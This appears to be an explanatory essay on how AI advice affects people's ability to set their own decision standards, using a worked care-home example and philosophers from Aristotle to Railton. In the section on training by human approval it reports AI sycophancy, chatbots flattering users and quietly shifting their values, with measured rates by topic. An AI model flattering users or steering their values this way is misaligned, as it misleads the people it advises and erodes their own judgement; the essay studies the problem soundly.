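# Value judgement and epistemic dependence in people advised by AI

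## AI advice and the standards by which decisions are judged

AI advice consists of the forecasts, options, arguments or recommendations that an AI system gives to a person who still makes the decision. For example, a chatbot might compare two routes for a traveller or explain a drug's side effects to a patient. Such advice can improve a decision only relative to a standard, which is the set of criteria, weights and limits that someone uses to judge whether a decision or its outcome is good or bad. A traveller who wants to arrive early would judge a faster inland route better than a slower coastal one, unless seeing the coast mattered more to them.

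In the simplest case, the person being advised supplies the standard for judging a decision and the adviser supplies information. In many real cases the division is less clear, because people ask chatbots what they ought to care about, and even a factual answer can make one consideration seem more important than another. The person may then judge the advice by a standard that came partly from the adviser. This raises the question of whether people who get such help can still reliably set the standards for their own decisions. An adviser may make someone better at reaching goals while leaving their ability to choose goals unchanged or weaker.

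### How many people ask AI for personal advice

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February, in which 49% used AI chatbots. One in five adults used them for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support or advice. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 US adult citizens from early April, 25% had at some time used AI to get advice on a personal matter, while 50% had not and would not consider it. The wording probably explains part of the gap between 10% and 25%, since "a personal matter" covers much more than emotional support.

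The broadest survey is Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (May 2026), which found that 27% of US adult internet users had turned to AI for at least one personal or social purpose in the previous six months. Those purposes include amusement, so the figure overstates how many people wanted advice. Within this group, 31% had used a chatbot to explore how to deal with a major family issue (about 8% of all adult internet users), and 26% had used one to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. In the same group, 59% found AI very or moderately helpful in making personal decisions, and 35% said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much.

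Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from March and April. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they themselves should do, rather than asking for information. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The only figure for ChatGPT is third-hand. Главком's *Штучний інтелект втрутився в особисте життя мільйонів*, a Ukrainian news report, relays a New York Times account of an internal OpenAI document that put life advice at about 15% of conversations.

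These numbers establish that the practice is common. They do not show how often the advice changed what anyone cared about.

### The three parts of a decision

A decision has three parts: the options, beliefs about what each option would lead to, and a standard for ranking the results. The following example uses invented numbers to show each part separately.

A daughter has to arrange care for her elderly father, and she consults an AI adviser. She is weighing two options, a care home and her father's own home with paid support. She cares about his safety and his independence, and she scores each option on both from 0 to 10. The care home gets 9 for safety and 3 for independence. His own home gets 5 for safety and 8 for independence. If *w* is the weight she puts on safety, a number between 0 and 1, then the value of an option is

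*w* × safety + (1 − *w*) × independence.

The care home is therefore worth 3 + 6*w*, and his own home is worth 8 − 3*w*. With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), the values are 6.0 and 6.5, so he stays at home. The care home scores higher only when *w* is greater than 5/9, or about 0.56. A daughter who feels that the two goods matter about equally is close to this threshold, and a small increase in *w* would reverse the decision without any change in the facts.

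The formula leaves out much of what a standard can contain. A standard may include limits as well as weights, so the daughter might refuse any option that scores below 4 on safety. It also includes a choice of criteria, and this one omits what her father wants and the burden the arrangement would place on her. The scores involve judgement too, because someone has to decide how many falls a year make a 5, and whether independence means choosing one's own bedtime or being able to walk to the shops. The example uses *w* to represent all of this because a single number is easy to follow.

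*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, makes a similar distinction. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead them to believe, falsely, that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might also press them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. They would then have the facts right but reach a judgement at odds with their own values. The paper's third case is an action that fails to express the person's values, such as a public comment drafted by an AI that misstates their position. The paper does not treat the list of options as a separate source of error, but in the care decision the list matters as much as the forecasts do.

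### Where advice can enter

Suppose the daughter starts from equal weights and the adviser changes one thing at a time. It might give a gloomier forecast, lowering the score for her father's safety at home from 5 to 3. It might mention an option she had not heard of, such as a flat in sheltered housing with staff on call, which scores 7 on both criteria. Or it might argue that safety should come first for a man of his age, and she then raises *w* from 0.5 to 0.6.

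| What changes | Care home | Own home with support | Sheltered flat | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*w* = 0.5) | 6.0 | 6.5 | not on the list | Own home |
| Forecast: safety at home is 3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | not on the list | Care home |
| Options: the flat joins the list | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | Sheltered flat |
| Weight: *w* = 0.6 | 6.6 | 6.2 | not on the list | Care home |

The daughter sends her father to the care home whether she adopts the new forecast or the new weight, so the two decisions look identical to an observer. They differ in what could later show that the advice was bad. A forecast about falls is a claim about the world. The daughter may never learn how her father would have managed at home, but someone could compare the forecast with records of other people in his position.

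Missing options are harder to detect, because nothing in the advice shows that one was left out. If the adviser never mentions the sheltered flat, the daughter will miss the choice that her own standard ranks highest, even if everything the adviser says about the other two is accurate. The flat ranks highest for any weight between one third and two thirds, so she would not need unusual values to be worse off from the omission.

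Once she has moved the weight to 0.6, she will probably also use it to judge how the decision turned out. Suppose her father is safe and somewhat bored in the care home. With the new weight, the care home scores 6.6 against 6.2 for the alternative, and the advice looks sound, but with the weight she held before the conversation it scores 6.0 against 6.5, and the advice looks like a mistake. She cannot work out which weight to use from what happens to her father.

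The adviser may have done nothing wrong. Perhaps she had not considered that a broken hip would also end his independence, and she would have chosen 0.6 if she had thought about it for longer. People regularly revise their standards for good reasons, often because someone talked to them. The worry is value distortion, a change in a person's standard that comes from something other than good reasons or relevant experience, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not the change is a distortion.

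### Epistemic dependence

At least for the forecasts, it would be poor advice to tell the daughter simply to check what the adviser says and think for herself about the rest. A person is epistemically dependent when they hold a belief on someone else's word and cannot assess the grounds for it themselves. The classic discussion of this is *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), a paper by the philosopher John Hardwig on what it means to believe something on an expert's authority.

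Hardwig describes a layperson who has not carried out the inquiry behind a claim, is not competent to do so and perhaps never could be, and cannot assess the expert's evidence or may not even understand it. He argues that such a person can still believe the claim rationally, provided they have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. He points out that this is an odd sort of support, because it concerns the expert and adds nothing to the case for the claim itself. The daughter may have sound grounds for trusting a forecast about falls, such as its source's good record, without having learned anything new about falls.

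He argues, roughly, that this is reasonable because the members of any complex society together know far more that bears on a person's beliefs than one person could learn. Someone who insisted on judging everything independently would have to rely on crude and untested opinions, and would be wrong more often. So a rational person sometimes defers to an expert, adopting a view because the expert holds it. A second opinion does not remove the dependence, since it only adds another expert to the chain.

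Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. No single author could have done the experiment, and many would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. If dependence on others disqualified a belief, it would disqualify much of modern science.

Three points in and around this argument matter for AI advice.

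Hardwig discusses only propositions for which there is evidence. "Men of this age with this condition fall about twice a year" is clearly one. Whether "safety deserves a weight of 0.6" is another depends on what, if anything, makes a standard right or wrong, which philosophers dispute. His defence of deference therefore covers the daughter's forecasts but does not automatically extend to her weights.

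He also assumes that a layperson can usually find someone better informed, though he admits that laypeople will detect only the more obvious frauds and incompetents. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that AI makes it harder to judge the reliability of individual answers. A radiologist can see when a patient fails to hold their breath during a scan, and knows that the image will be poor. AI systems mostly lack such warning signs, so users must rely on general claims about a system's accuracy and cannot tell which outputs to question. The paper treats this as a threat to competence, and lists separately the danger that people's values shift without their noticing while they use AI to pursue their goals.

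Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the matter. He thinks suspicion of bias matters more for laypeople than for experts, because only experts can test a biased colleague's arguments on their merits. A person who depends on an adviser therefore has reason to ask what the adviser gains by pleasing them.

### Training on human approval

This question applies to an AI system even if it wants nothing, because its training can favour pleasing answers. Sharma and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. Developers then collect people's judgements of its answers and use them to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Further training rewards the language model for answers that the preference model scores highly, so it comes to produce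 the kind of answer people approve of. Developers now also use other methods, including artificial examples written to fit a document that sets out how the model should behave, but human feedback is still central.

A known side effect of training AI systems on human feedback is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Most of this feedback records what people liked at the time, and few datasets include what they thought of the advice a year later.

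Developers can correct a model's factual answers using evidence other than users' approval. For example, they can compare a forecast that users liked with what happened, and penalise the model if it was wrong. They have no comparable way to check advice about values. If the daughter writes that she lies awake worrying about her father, a reply that puts safety first will probably please her. She might approve of it because it is right or because it lets her stop worrying, and her rating would be the same in both cases.

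There is some evidence that people approve of AI conversations that may influence them badly. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations that Claude users had rated, and picked out those that could leave a person with distorted beliefs, or in which the person handed moral judgements or value-laden decisions to the AI. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the more troubling reply higher. The ratings come only from people who chose to give feedback, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply like to defer. Even so, the result raises a concern about any training method that relies on immediate approval.

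Anthropic used an automated grader to measure sycophancy in its sample of requests for guidance. The grader found it in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, subjects where users have few facts to check a flattering answer against. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against an answer and 9% when they did not. The grader was itself a Claude model and may have misjudged some conversations, but the pattern is what one would expect if training rewards agreement.

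Anthropic responded by training its next models on artificial relationship cases, with a separate copy of Claude grading the answers against the company's written principles for the model. Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of its predecessor. Anthropic does not claim to know how much of the drop came from the new training, since other things had also changed between the two models. If such methods work, the advice depends less on what the user already believes and more on a standard the developer wrote. When the daughter asks how much her father's safety should count, that standard may be no closer to her considered view than the flattering answer was.

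## Being good at reaching a goal and being good at choosing it

An AI adviser might find the daughter a suitable care home in an afternoon instead of the month she would have needed, but leave her no better at deciding how much safety should count. Finding the home requires instrumental competence, the skill of finding and carrying out what best meets a given standard. Deciding how much safety should count requires evaluative competence, the skill of setting, applying and revising the standard itself. In the notation of the care decision, a person with instrumental competence takes *w* as given and reliably finds the option with the highest value, while a person with evaluative competence reliably arrives at a suitable *w*, along with suitable criteria and limits.

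Because both are skills, one good result does not show that a person has either. If the daughter settles on equal weights only because 0.5 is a round number, she may have the right weights by luck and choose badly in the next case. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a similar distinction for AI systems between producing morally acceptable answers and producing them for morally appropriate reasons.

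### What evaluative competence consists of

Evaluative competence has four parts.

- **Noticing** what matters. The daughter might realise that a move would end her father's weekly card game, which neither of her two criteria mentions.
- **Weighing** it. She has to decide how much the card game counts against a lower risk of falls.
- **Applying** the standard to a case. A front door that staff lock at nine may cost a man little independence if he never goes out after dark.
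- **Revising** the standard for good reasons, and otherwise leaving it alone. Seeing her father's spirits sink during a trial fortnight in a home is a good reason to revise. A frightening brochure probably is not.

A person can be good at some of these and poor at others. The nearest experimental evidence is about AI systems, not the people they advise. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave 12 short moral scenarios from earlier studies to six language models and to members of the public. Each respondent listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models did significantly better than the public at identifying the morally relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks.

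The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios that left out the morally loaded wording and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. The estimates imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat the human answers at this about 53% of the time in the first experiment and about 41% in the second. The models still gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The assessors may also have been influenced by style, and the researchers had picked the best of several human answers for each scenario.

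The contrast between the two experiments matters more here than the scores. Whoever wrote the published scenarios had already removed most irrelevant details, and a person who describes her own problem to a chatbot edits in the same way. If the daughter types three sentences about falls and leaves out the card game, the chatbot can weigh only what she thought to mention, though it might ask her what else matters to him. Even in the harder experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than the public at spotting missing information, but worse at identifying what mattered in the text it had.

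Noticing morally relevant facts is also hard to score, because there is no agreed list of them for a messy situation. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) therefore tests whether a model picks out the same features of a scenario after morally irrelevant changes to it. A model that always overlooked the same consideration could pass this test.

### Aristotle, Hume and Bostrom on ends and means

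Aristotle draws this distinction in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He describes cleverness as the ability to do whatever leads to the goal a person has set. He praises cleverness when the goal is noble and calls it ruthless when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom, which some translators call prudence, requires both cleverness and the right goal, which he holds that moral virtue supplies.

He supports this by arguing that reasoning about what to do begins from a premise about what is best. Only a good person sees that premise correctly, because wickedness distorts people's view of it. So nobody can be practically wise without being good, and someone who reasons flawlessly from a bad premise is merely clever. A reader could reject the claim that only good people see the premise correctly and still accept the distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom, because it requires only that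 skill at finding means does not supply the premise about what is best.

Applying a standard also takes experience. In the same book, Aristotle says that a person who knows white meat is healthy, but not which meats are white, will not produce health, while someone who knows that chicken is healthy probably will. Scholars disagree about how much of this ability is part of wisdom itself. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* defends a reading on which the wise person has a knowledge of what is fine that nobody else has, and needs cunning to act on it well.

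David Hume gave reason a smaller role. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reason discovers relations between ideas, or between causes and effects. Learning that one thing causes another does not motivate someone who is indifferent to both. A desire, unlike a belief, does not represent the world as being a certain way, so it cannot be false. Hume concludes that a desire can be unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief about what exists or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, the mistake is strictly in the belief. On this view, a man is not unreasonable merely because he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

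If Hume is right, people cannot reason their way to correct final ends, but they can still exercise much of their evaluative competence. He observes that he may want a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and stop wanting it once someone convinces him that it is not. Many of the daughter's attitudes probably depend on beliefs in this way. Hume also separates calm desires, such as kindness to children, from violent ones, such as sudden fear, and calls it strength of mind when the calm ones prevail. A follower of Hume could therefore criticise a weight that the daughter chose in a panic on the night after a fall, if it conflicts with what she steadily wants.

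The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applies a similar separation to artificial minds in *The Superintelligent Will*. He proposes the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

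The thesis does not require Hume to be right. Bostrom argues that even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an agent could plan very well and still be unable to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man might plan efficiently and use that skill to move all his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

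Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and goals as independent, partly because he defines intelligence without any ability to assess goals. The thesis is about which minds are possible, as is the narrower version that Armstrong defends in *General Purpose Intelligence*. It means that we can't infer from an adviser's brilliant planning that its goals are good, but it doesn't show how often actual people who are good at reaching goals are also good at choosing them.

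### Prediction, judgement and scoring

Economists have put the distinction into a formal model of decisions. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), a person chooses an action *x* without knowing the state of the world, θ. The payoff is *u*(*x*, θ). A prediction, *s*, tells the person how likely each state is, and the best action is the one that maximises the expected payoff:

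max over *x* of ∫ *u*(*x*, θ) d*F*(θ | *s*),

where *F*(θ | *s*) is the probability distribution over states after the prediction. Textbook decision theory takes the function *u* as known. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that people have to work it out, at some cost in time and effort, and they call this work judgement.

Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment that may be fraudulent. If, to use invented figures, approving a fraud costs the bank $90 and refusing an honest customer costs it $10, the bank should refuse any payment with more than a 10% chance of being fraudulent. If honest customers tend to leave after a refusal, so that refusing one also costs $90, the threshold rises to 50%. The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a 30% chance of fraud in the first case and approve it in the second. It could not find out which case it was in by using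 a better fraud detector.

Judgement in this sense is narrower than evaluative competence. In the model, the payoffs already exist and the person discovers them, so the person can weigh considerations and apply a standard but has little room to revise one. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that only humans can exercise this judgement, because they thought an AI had no way to infer what a person values. That assumption is dated, since chatbots now readily suggest how much different considerations should count.

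Their later work uses "judgement" in another sense. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes the skill of implementing an improvement from the ability to spot opportunities for one (opportunity judgement) and the ability to tell which action suits a given situation (payoff judgement). In its model, AI tools replace some of the implementation skill, always make opportunity judgement more valuable and usually make payoff judgement more valuable too. Its example of payoff judgement is a physician choosing a treatment after a diagnosis. Much of that ability is knowing which treatments work, which is instrumental competence.

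"Evaluation" is ambiguous in the same way. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) considers what would happen if machines could assess documents, proposals and cases cheaply enough for organisations to do it all the time. (Jev is a model that TypeSafe AI built for fast, structured decisions.) Hill separates scoring something against a criterion from deciding which criteria matter. A system can show that a proposal meets every item on a checklist, or that an investment clears a required rate of return, without showing that these were the right requirements. If a criterion is bad, a system that scores with perfect consistency will only apply the bad criterion to more cases.

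Hill's argument is conceptual and uses no data, and Hill does not claim that people are better than machines at choosing criteria. Hill does make clear that machine scoring belongs with instrumental competence, even though people call it evaluation. An AI adviser can correctly calculate the value of every care option at *w* = 0.8 without establishing that 0.8 is a sensible weight.

### Better options under a mistaken standard

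Suppose that the right weight for the daughter is 0.5 and that she mistakenly uses 0.8. I leave aside for now what would make 0.5 right. Her AI adviser is honest and accurate, and it accepts her weight. It finds two more options, a nursing unit with constant supervision (C) and a flat with a live-in carer (D).

| Option | Safety | Independence | Value at the right weight (0.5) | Value at her weight (0.8) |
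|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Own home with support | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| C: nursing unit | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| D: flat with carer | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.2 |

Without the adviser, she picks the care home. By the right standard it is worth 6.0, and she could have had 6.5, so she loses 0.5 through her mistake. With the adviser's help, she would pick D, worth 7.5, if she used the right weight. She uses her own weight instead and picks C, worth 5.5, so she now loses 2.0. By her own scoring, her choice has improved from 7.8 to 8.2, so she has every reason to be pleased with the advice.

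A little algebra explains the increase. Call an option's safety score minus its independence score its lean. The cost of the mistake is then

(error in the weight × difference in lean) − margin,

where the difference in lean is between the option she picks and the one she should have picked, and the margin is how far ahead she scores her own pick. At first the difference in lean is 9 and the margin is 2.2, so the cost is 0.3 × 9 − 2.2 = 0.5. With four options the difference is 10 and the margin is 1.0, so the cost is 0.3 × 10 − 1.0 = 2.0. Most of the increase comes from the smaller margin. D is a much better alternative than her father's own home, even by her scoring, but not quite good enough for her to choose it.

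The formula also limits the loss. Because the margin cannot be negative, the loss is never more than the error in the weight times the difference in lean. With scores from 0 to 10, that difference is at most 20, so an error of 0.05 causes a loss of at most 1.0, however many options the adviser finds.

The result depends on the size of her error and on what the adviser finds. With all four options on the list, C ranks first only when *w* is above 0.7. If the daughter had used 0.6, she would have picked the care home unaided and lost 0.5. With the adviser's help, she would have picked D and lost nothing, despite her error.

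At a weight of 0.8, she would still choose the care home if she found only D. Her choice would then be worth 1.5 less than D, but her father would be no worse off than before. If she found only C, the value of her choice would fall to 5.5. An option that scored 10 for safety and 8 for independence would rank first at any weight between 0 and 1, so the wrong weight would do no harm. She could also protect herself by refusing any option that scored below 4 for independence. She would then reject both the care home and C and choose D, even with the wrong weight.

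So better help with reaching a goal makes a mistaken standard more harmful when the error is large and the new options force a sharp choice between the goods. It makes the mistake less harmful when some new option does well on everything the person might care about. Which of these is more common is an empirical question that we can't settle by arithmetic.

### Chess, medical treatment and raising a child

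Chess is the easy case because its rules define success. A player who copies a strong engine's moves wins more games without having to ask how much winning matters. Chess players call an engine's score for a position an "evaluation", but it is closer to a forecast of the result. Evaluative competence matters only for questions the rules don't settle, such as whether a mother should beat her six-year-old.

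In medicine the standard also looks settled, since nearly everyone wants to be healthy. Aristotle considers the objection that people could simply obey the wise, just as they want health but do not study medicine. Patients prescribed a short course of antibiotics do roughly that. Deferring is harder when a drug may add several months to a patient's life but make most of them miserable. Agrawal and colleagues describe a scan with a predicted 66.6% chance that a mass in the liver is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant and a 0.1% chance that it is not real. Someone still has to decide how bad an unnecessary biopsy would be compared with a missed cancer, and two patients with identical scans could reasonably disagree. Choosing a goal and reaching it remain distinct skills, though patients can hardly weigh a treatment's effects unless a doctor tells them what those effects are like.

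The goal is much less clear in raising a child. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) lists test scores, curiosity, inclusion, mastery of a discipline and preparation for civic life among the things a school might try to maximise. Even accurate forecasts of all five would not settle which matters most. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, accepts that grading educational advice by its results means first choosing which results count, and it bases that choice on the user's goal.

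Parents may not have a settled goal when they ask for advice. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) argues that in many tasks people start without a complete idea of success, and that their idea becomes clearer, or changes, as they compare possibilities. A couple who wanted a doctor in the family may find that they want something else for a daughter who draws all day. An activity can also be both a means and an end. Reading to a child at bedtime improves her vocabulary, but most parents would not swap it for an app that did so faster, because they value the reading itself.

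Even in parenting, some mistakes clearly involve only one of the two skills. Parents who hire a poor maths tutor have made an instrumental mistake. If the tutor is excellent but the child badly needed a rest, the parents may have made an evaluative one. Many decisions about children fall somewhere between, so a theory that sorted every parental choice into means or ends would misclassify many of them.

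### Abilities that both skills share

The overlap suggests an objection to worrying about AI advice. To weigh safety against independence, the daughter must imagine her father's days in each place and know what a fall or a locked door would lead to. She needs the same imagination and knowledge to find and compare care options. If AI improves these shared abilities, it may improve her evaluative competence along with her instrumental competence.

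This view has considerable merit. In Hume's fruit example, better information changes what someone wants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that AI can widen the range of goals people consider and make some goals feasible for the first time, but warns that AI can also disrupt how people set goals. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that new information can reveal a conflict between two of a person's goals.

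The four-option example can also support the objection. Suppose the daughter uses 0.8 because she believes that an old man who falls at home usually dies of it. An adviser that corrects this belief and describes an ordinary week in the nursing unit might bring her down to 0.65. That is still too high by the right standard, but it is below 0.7, so she would choose D and her mistake would do no harm.

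However, shared abilities make this improvement possible without making it likely. People use imagination and knowledge of consequences to meet whatever standard they already have, which is why Aristotle's clever person can also be ruthless. What the daughter learns depends partly on what she asks. If she asks the AI for the safest place within her budget, it will probably suggest C and describe its staffing in full, but say nothing about what her father would do all day. She would then know more about safety, which she already overrates.

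*When AI Does the Work* argues that people learn to choose their goals, and that they could lose practice at asking what to pursue if AI systems keep presenting them with goals that look ready to carry out. This is a conjecture, and an AI adviser that asked good questions might give people more practice.

The objection refutes the view that AI can improve only the choice of means. It does not show that a person who has become better at finding care has also become better at judging it, and the daughter's success at finding care would be poor evidence that her judgement had improved. Information cannot correct every mistaken weight either. If she knew all the relevant facts, vividly pictured her father's life in each place and still used a weight of 0.8, better forecasts would give her no reason to change it.

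## What could make a standard right or wrong

The example of the four care options assumed that 0.5 was the right weight for the daughter to put on safety. Anyone who says that an adviser distorted her standard, or that she chose a bad one herself, has to explain what makes a weight right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about this, and each answer implies that evaluative competence is a different skill.

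In the earlier case, the AI adviser persuades the daughter to move from equal weights to a weight of 0.6 on safety. The new weight might be a mistake because it does not match what she actually prefers, or what she would want if she were informed and rational. It might not reflect her deeper values, or might not follow from her other judgements about what she has reason to do. Or it might conflict with moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks.

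### Actual preferences

On the simplest account, the right weight is the one that matches the daughter's actual preferences. She can get it wrong, because people misjudge what they prefer. A weight of 0.6 on safety implies that she would give up three points of her father's independence to gain two points of safety, since 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2. If she rejects that trade whenever she imagines a real case, then 0.6 is the wrong weight. Evaluative competence on this account is mostly self-knowledge. An AI adviser could help by asking her about a series of such trades and working out which weight fits her answers. It could do harm by suggesting a number that she accepts because it sounds reasonable.

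The account works poorly when advice changes the preference itself. Suppose that after an hour of conversation she really prefers 0.6. If her standard has to match her present preferences, the new weight is correct, however the change came about. If it has to match the preferences she held before the conversation, every change is a mistake, even one that comes from learning something important.

Ignorance is another problem. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, yet the drug is not good for them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask which values AI systems should follow and point out that some people's preferences are sadistic. They allow that an assistant that can significantly affect only its user may do nothing wrong by following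 that user's preferences. This does not cover the daughter's adviser, because her father has to live with the result.

### What an informed and rational person would want

A thirsty person who learns that a glass holds poison stops wanting to drink from it. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) uses this case to show why many philosophers give more authority to informed desires than to actual ones. But it is hard to say how informed the person must be. Shemmer describes how the requirements grow until the person must know about every life open to them, understand this information, know what each life is like to live, and reason well about means. Someone who met these conditions might have little in common with the original person. A labourer would not necessarily benefit from a hard mathematical problem just because their informed counterpart has discovered the joy of proving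 theorems.

The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this difficulty in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of their own constitution, history and circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve their ends. He calls this idealized version of the person A+. On his account, roughly, something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, supposing A+ were to end up in A's position.

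In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. The liquids are good for Lonnie because of the state of his body and his situation, and Lonnie-Plus's wish merely reflects those facts.

This is an account of what is good for a person, but the daughter is choosing for someone else. Her father's informed counterpart might want him to stay at home even if hers would want him in care. Railton bases moral rightness on what people would rationally approve of if they were fully informed and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. The daughter's own informed wishes would not determine what is right if they neglected her father's interests.

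Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), applies a similar idea to reasons for action. He holds that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, which includes having true beliefs and a coherent set of desires. Smith argues that all fully rational people would agree about what people have reason to do. Railton does not need such agreement, since he expects what is good for people to vary with their constitution and circumstances.

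On this account, evaluative competence is the ability to arrive at roughly the weight one's informed counterpart would recommend. Railton thinks people often do this by trial and error. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens to buy a lemon-lime soda and feels better. After several trips, he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. Railton admits that this process is unreliable where feedback is scarce. He adds that culture lets people learn from many other people's experiences but can also teach them to want things that are bad for them.

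The daughter will probably choose care for her father only once, and he will feel most of the consequences, so she can learn little by trial and error. An AI adviser could tell her what thousands of other families learned, but it could just as easily pass on an exaggerated fear of falls that those families shared.

### Why an advised person is not simply closer to the ideal

An advised person can resemble a partly idealised one. After talking to the adviser, the daughter knows more, pictures the options more vividly and makes fewer errors of reasoning. These improvements don't guarantee that her new weight is closer to the one her informed counterpart would recommend, though they can make it seem so.

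Learning something true can move her further from the informed weight. Suppose that vivid knowledge of what a broken hip does to an old man would raise her weight by 0.1, and that vivid knowledge of an ordinary month in a care home would lower it by 0.1. If she learned both, she would end at 0.5, where she began. An adviser that teaches her only about the hip moves her to 0.6.

Railton suggests that we could work out what A+ would want by adding up many small changes in belief, but only if their order does not affect the final result. He calls this a big "if". He also warns that giving someone information can disturb the interests it was meant to reveal.

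A well-informed adviser may also not share the daughter's concerns. Shemmer imagines that John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's wish is evidence of his own goals, but not of what is good for the neighbour. Shemmer argues that the same problem can arise between a person and their own informed counterpart, who may have acquired new goals. A counterpart who has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require may want the actual person to convert too, even though converting would be unreasonable for that person.

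It would be circular to require the counterpart to be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting what is good for the person, and that is what the account was supposed to explain. Shemmer instead proposes that the actual person must in principle be able to reasonably accept the advice, even if only because someone they have good reason to trust could see its justification. This condition seems sensible for AI advice too, and merely asserting that a better-informed daughter would choose 0.6 does not meet it.

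### Rosati's objection

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that a fully informed counterpart of a person could set the standard for what is good for that person. She begins with choices, such as between a religious and a secular life, where either path would change what the person values. Norlin (1995) explains her main argument in a review.

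1. To say which of two lives is better for a person, the informed counterpart must fully appreciate both.
2. Fully appreciating some lives requires a certain kind of character.
3. Some lives require characters that exclude each other. A life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness are an example.
4. A counterpart who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own from which to prefer either.

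So no single viewpoint covers all the relevant lives. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream does not raise this problem, because a person's tastes stay the same whichever flavour they pick.

The objection matters for the daughter if her choice would change who she becomes. If her father stays at home, she might organise her weeks around him and come to see caring as the centre of her life. If he moves, she might take a job abroad and come to value that life just as much. An AI adviser can describe both futures in detail, but this doesn't give her a neutral position from which to compare them. The objection is much weaker if the only issue is a small difference in how much weight to give safety.

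Norlin replies that Rosati does not prove that such a counterpart is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to hard problems. He also points out that her argument is aimed at accounts that require a person to know everything about the options. We could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that version. This reply is plausible, but it is awkward for advised people, because what the daughter is capable of knowing may depend on the help she has. A better adviser could therefore change which weight is right for her.

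Railton's account allows A+ to find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case more than one weight would be right. This covers ties, but not cases where A+ cannot compare the sets.

Rosati also argues that people may not care what their informed counterparts want. Norlin compares them to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants them to. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) develops a related difficulty. In its example, David is miserable in a foreign country and does not know about a music festival nearby. If we can tell what David's counterpart would want only by already knowing that music is good for him, the account is circular. If we infer it from his present tastes, his good depends on his existing attitudes after all. If we rely on tastes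 he would acquire only by becoming fully informed, the festival may mean nothing to him as he is.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati by counting personal ideals among a person's motives. If the daughter wants to be someone who would notice her father's loneliness, she has a reason to care what a more perceptive version of herself would choose. This reply applies only to people who have such ideals.

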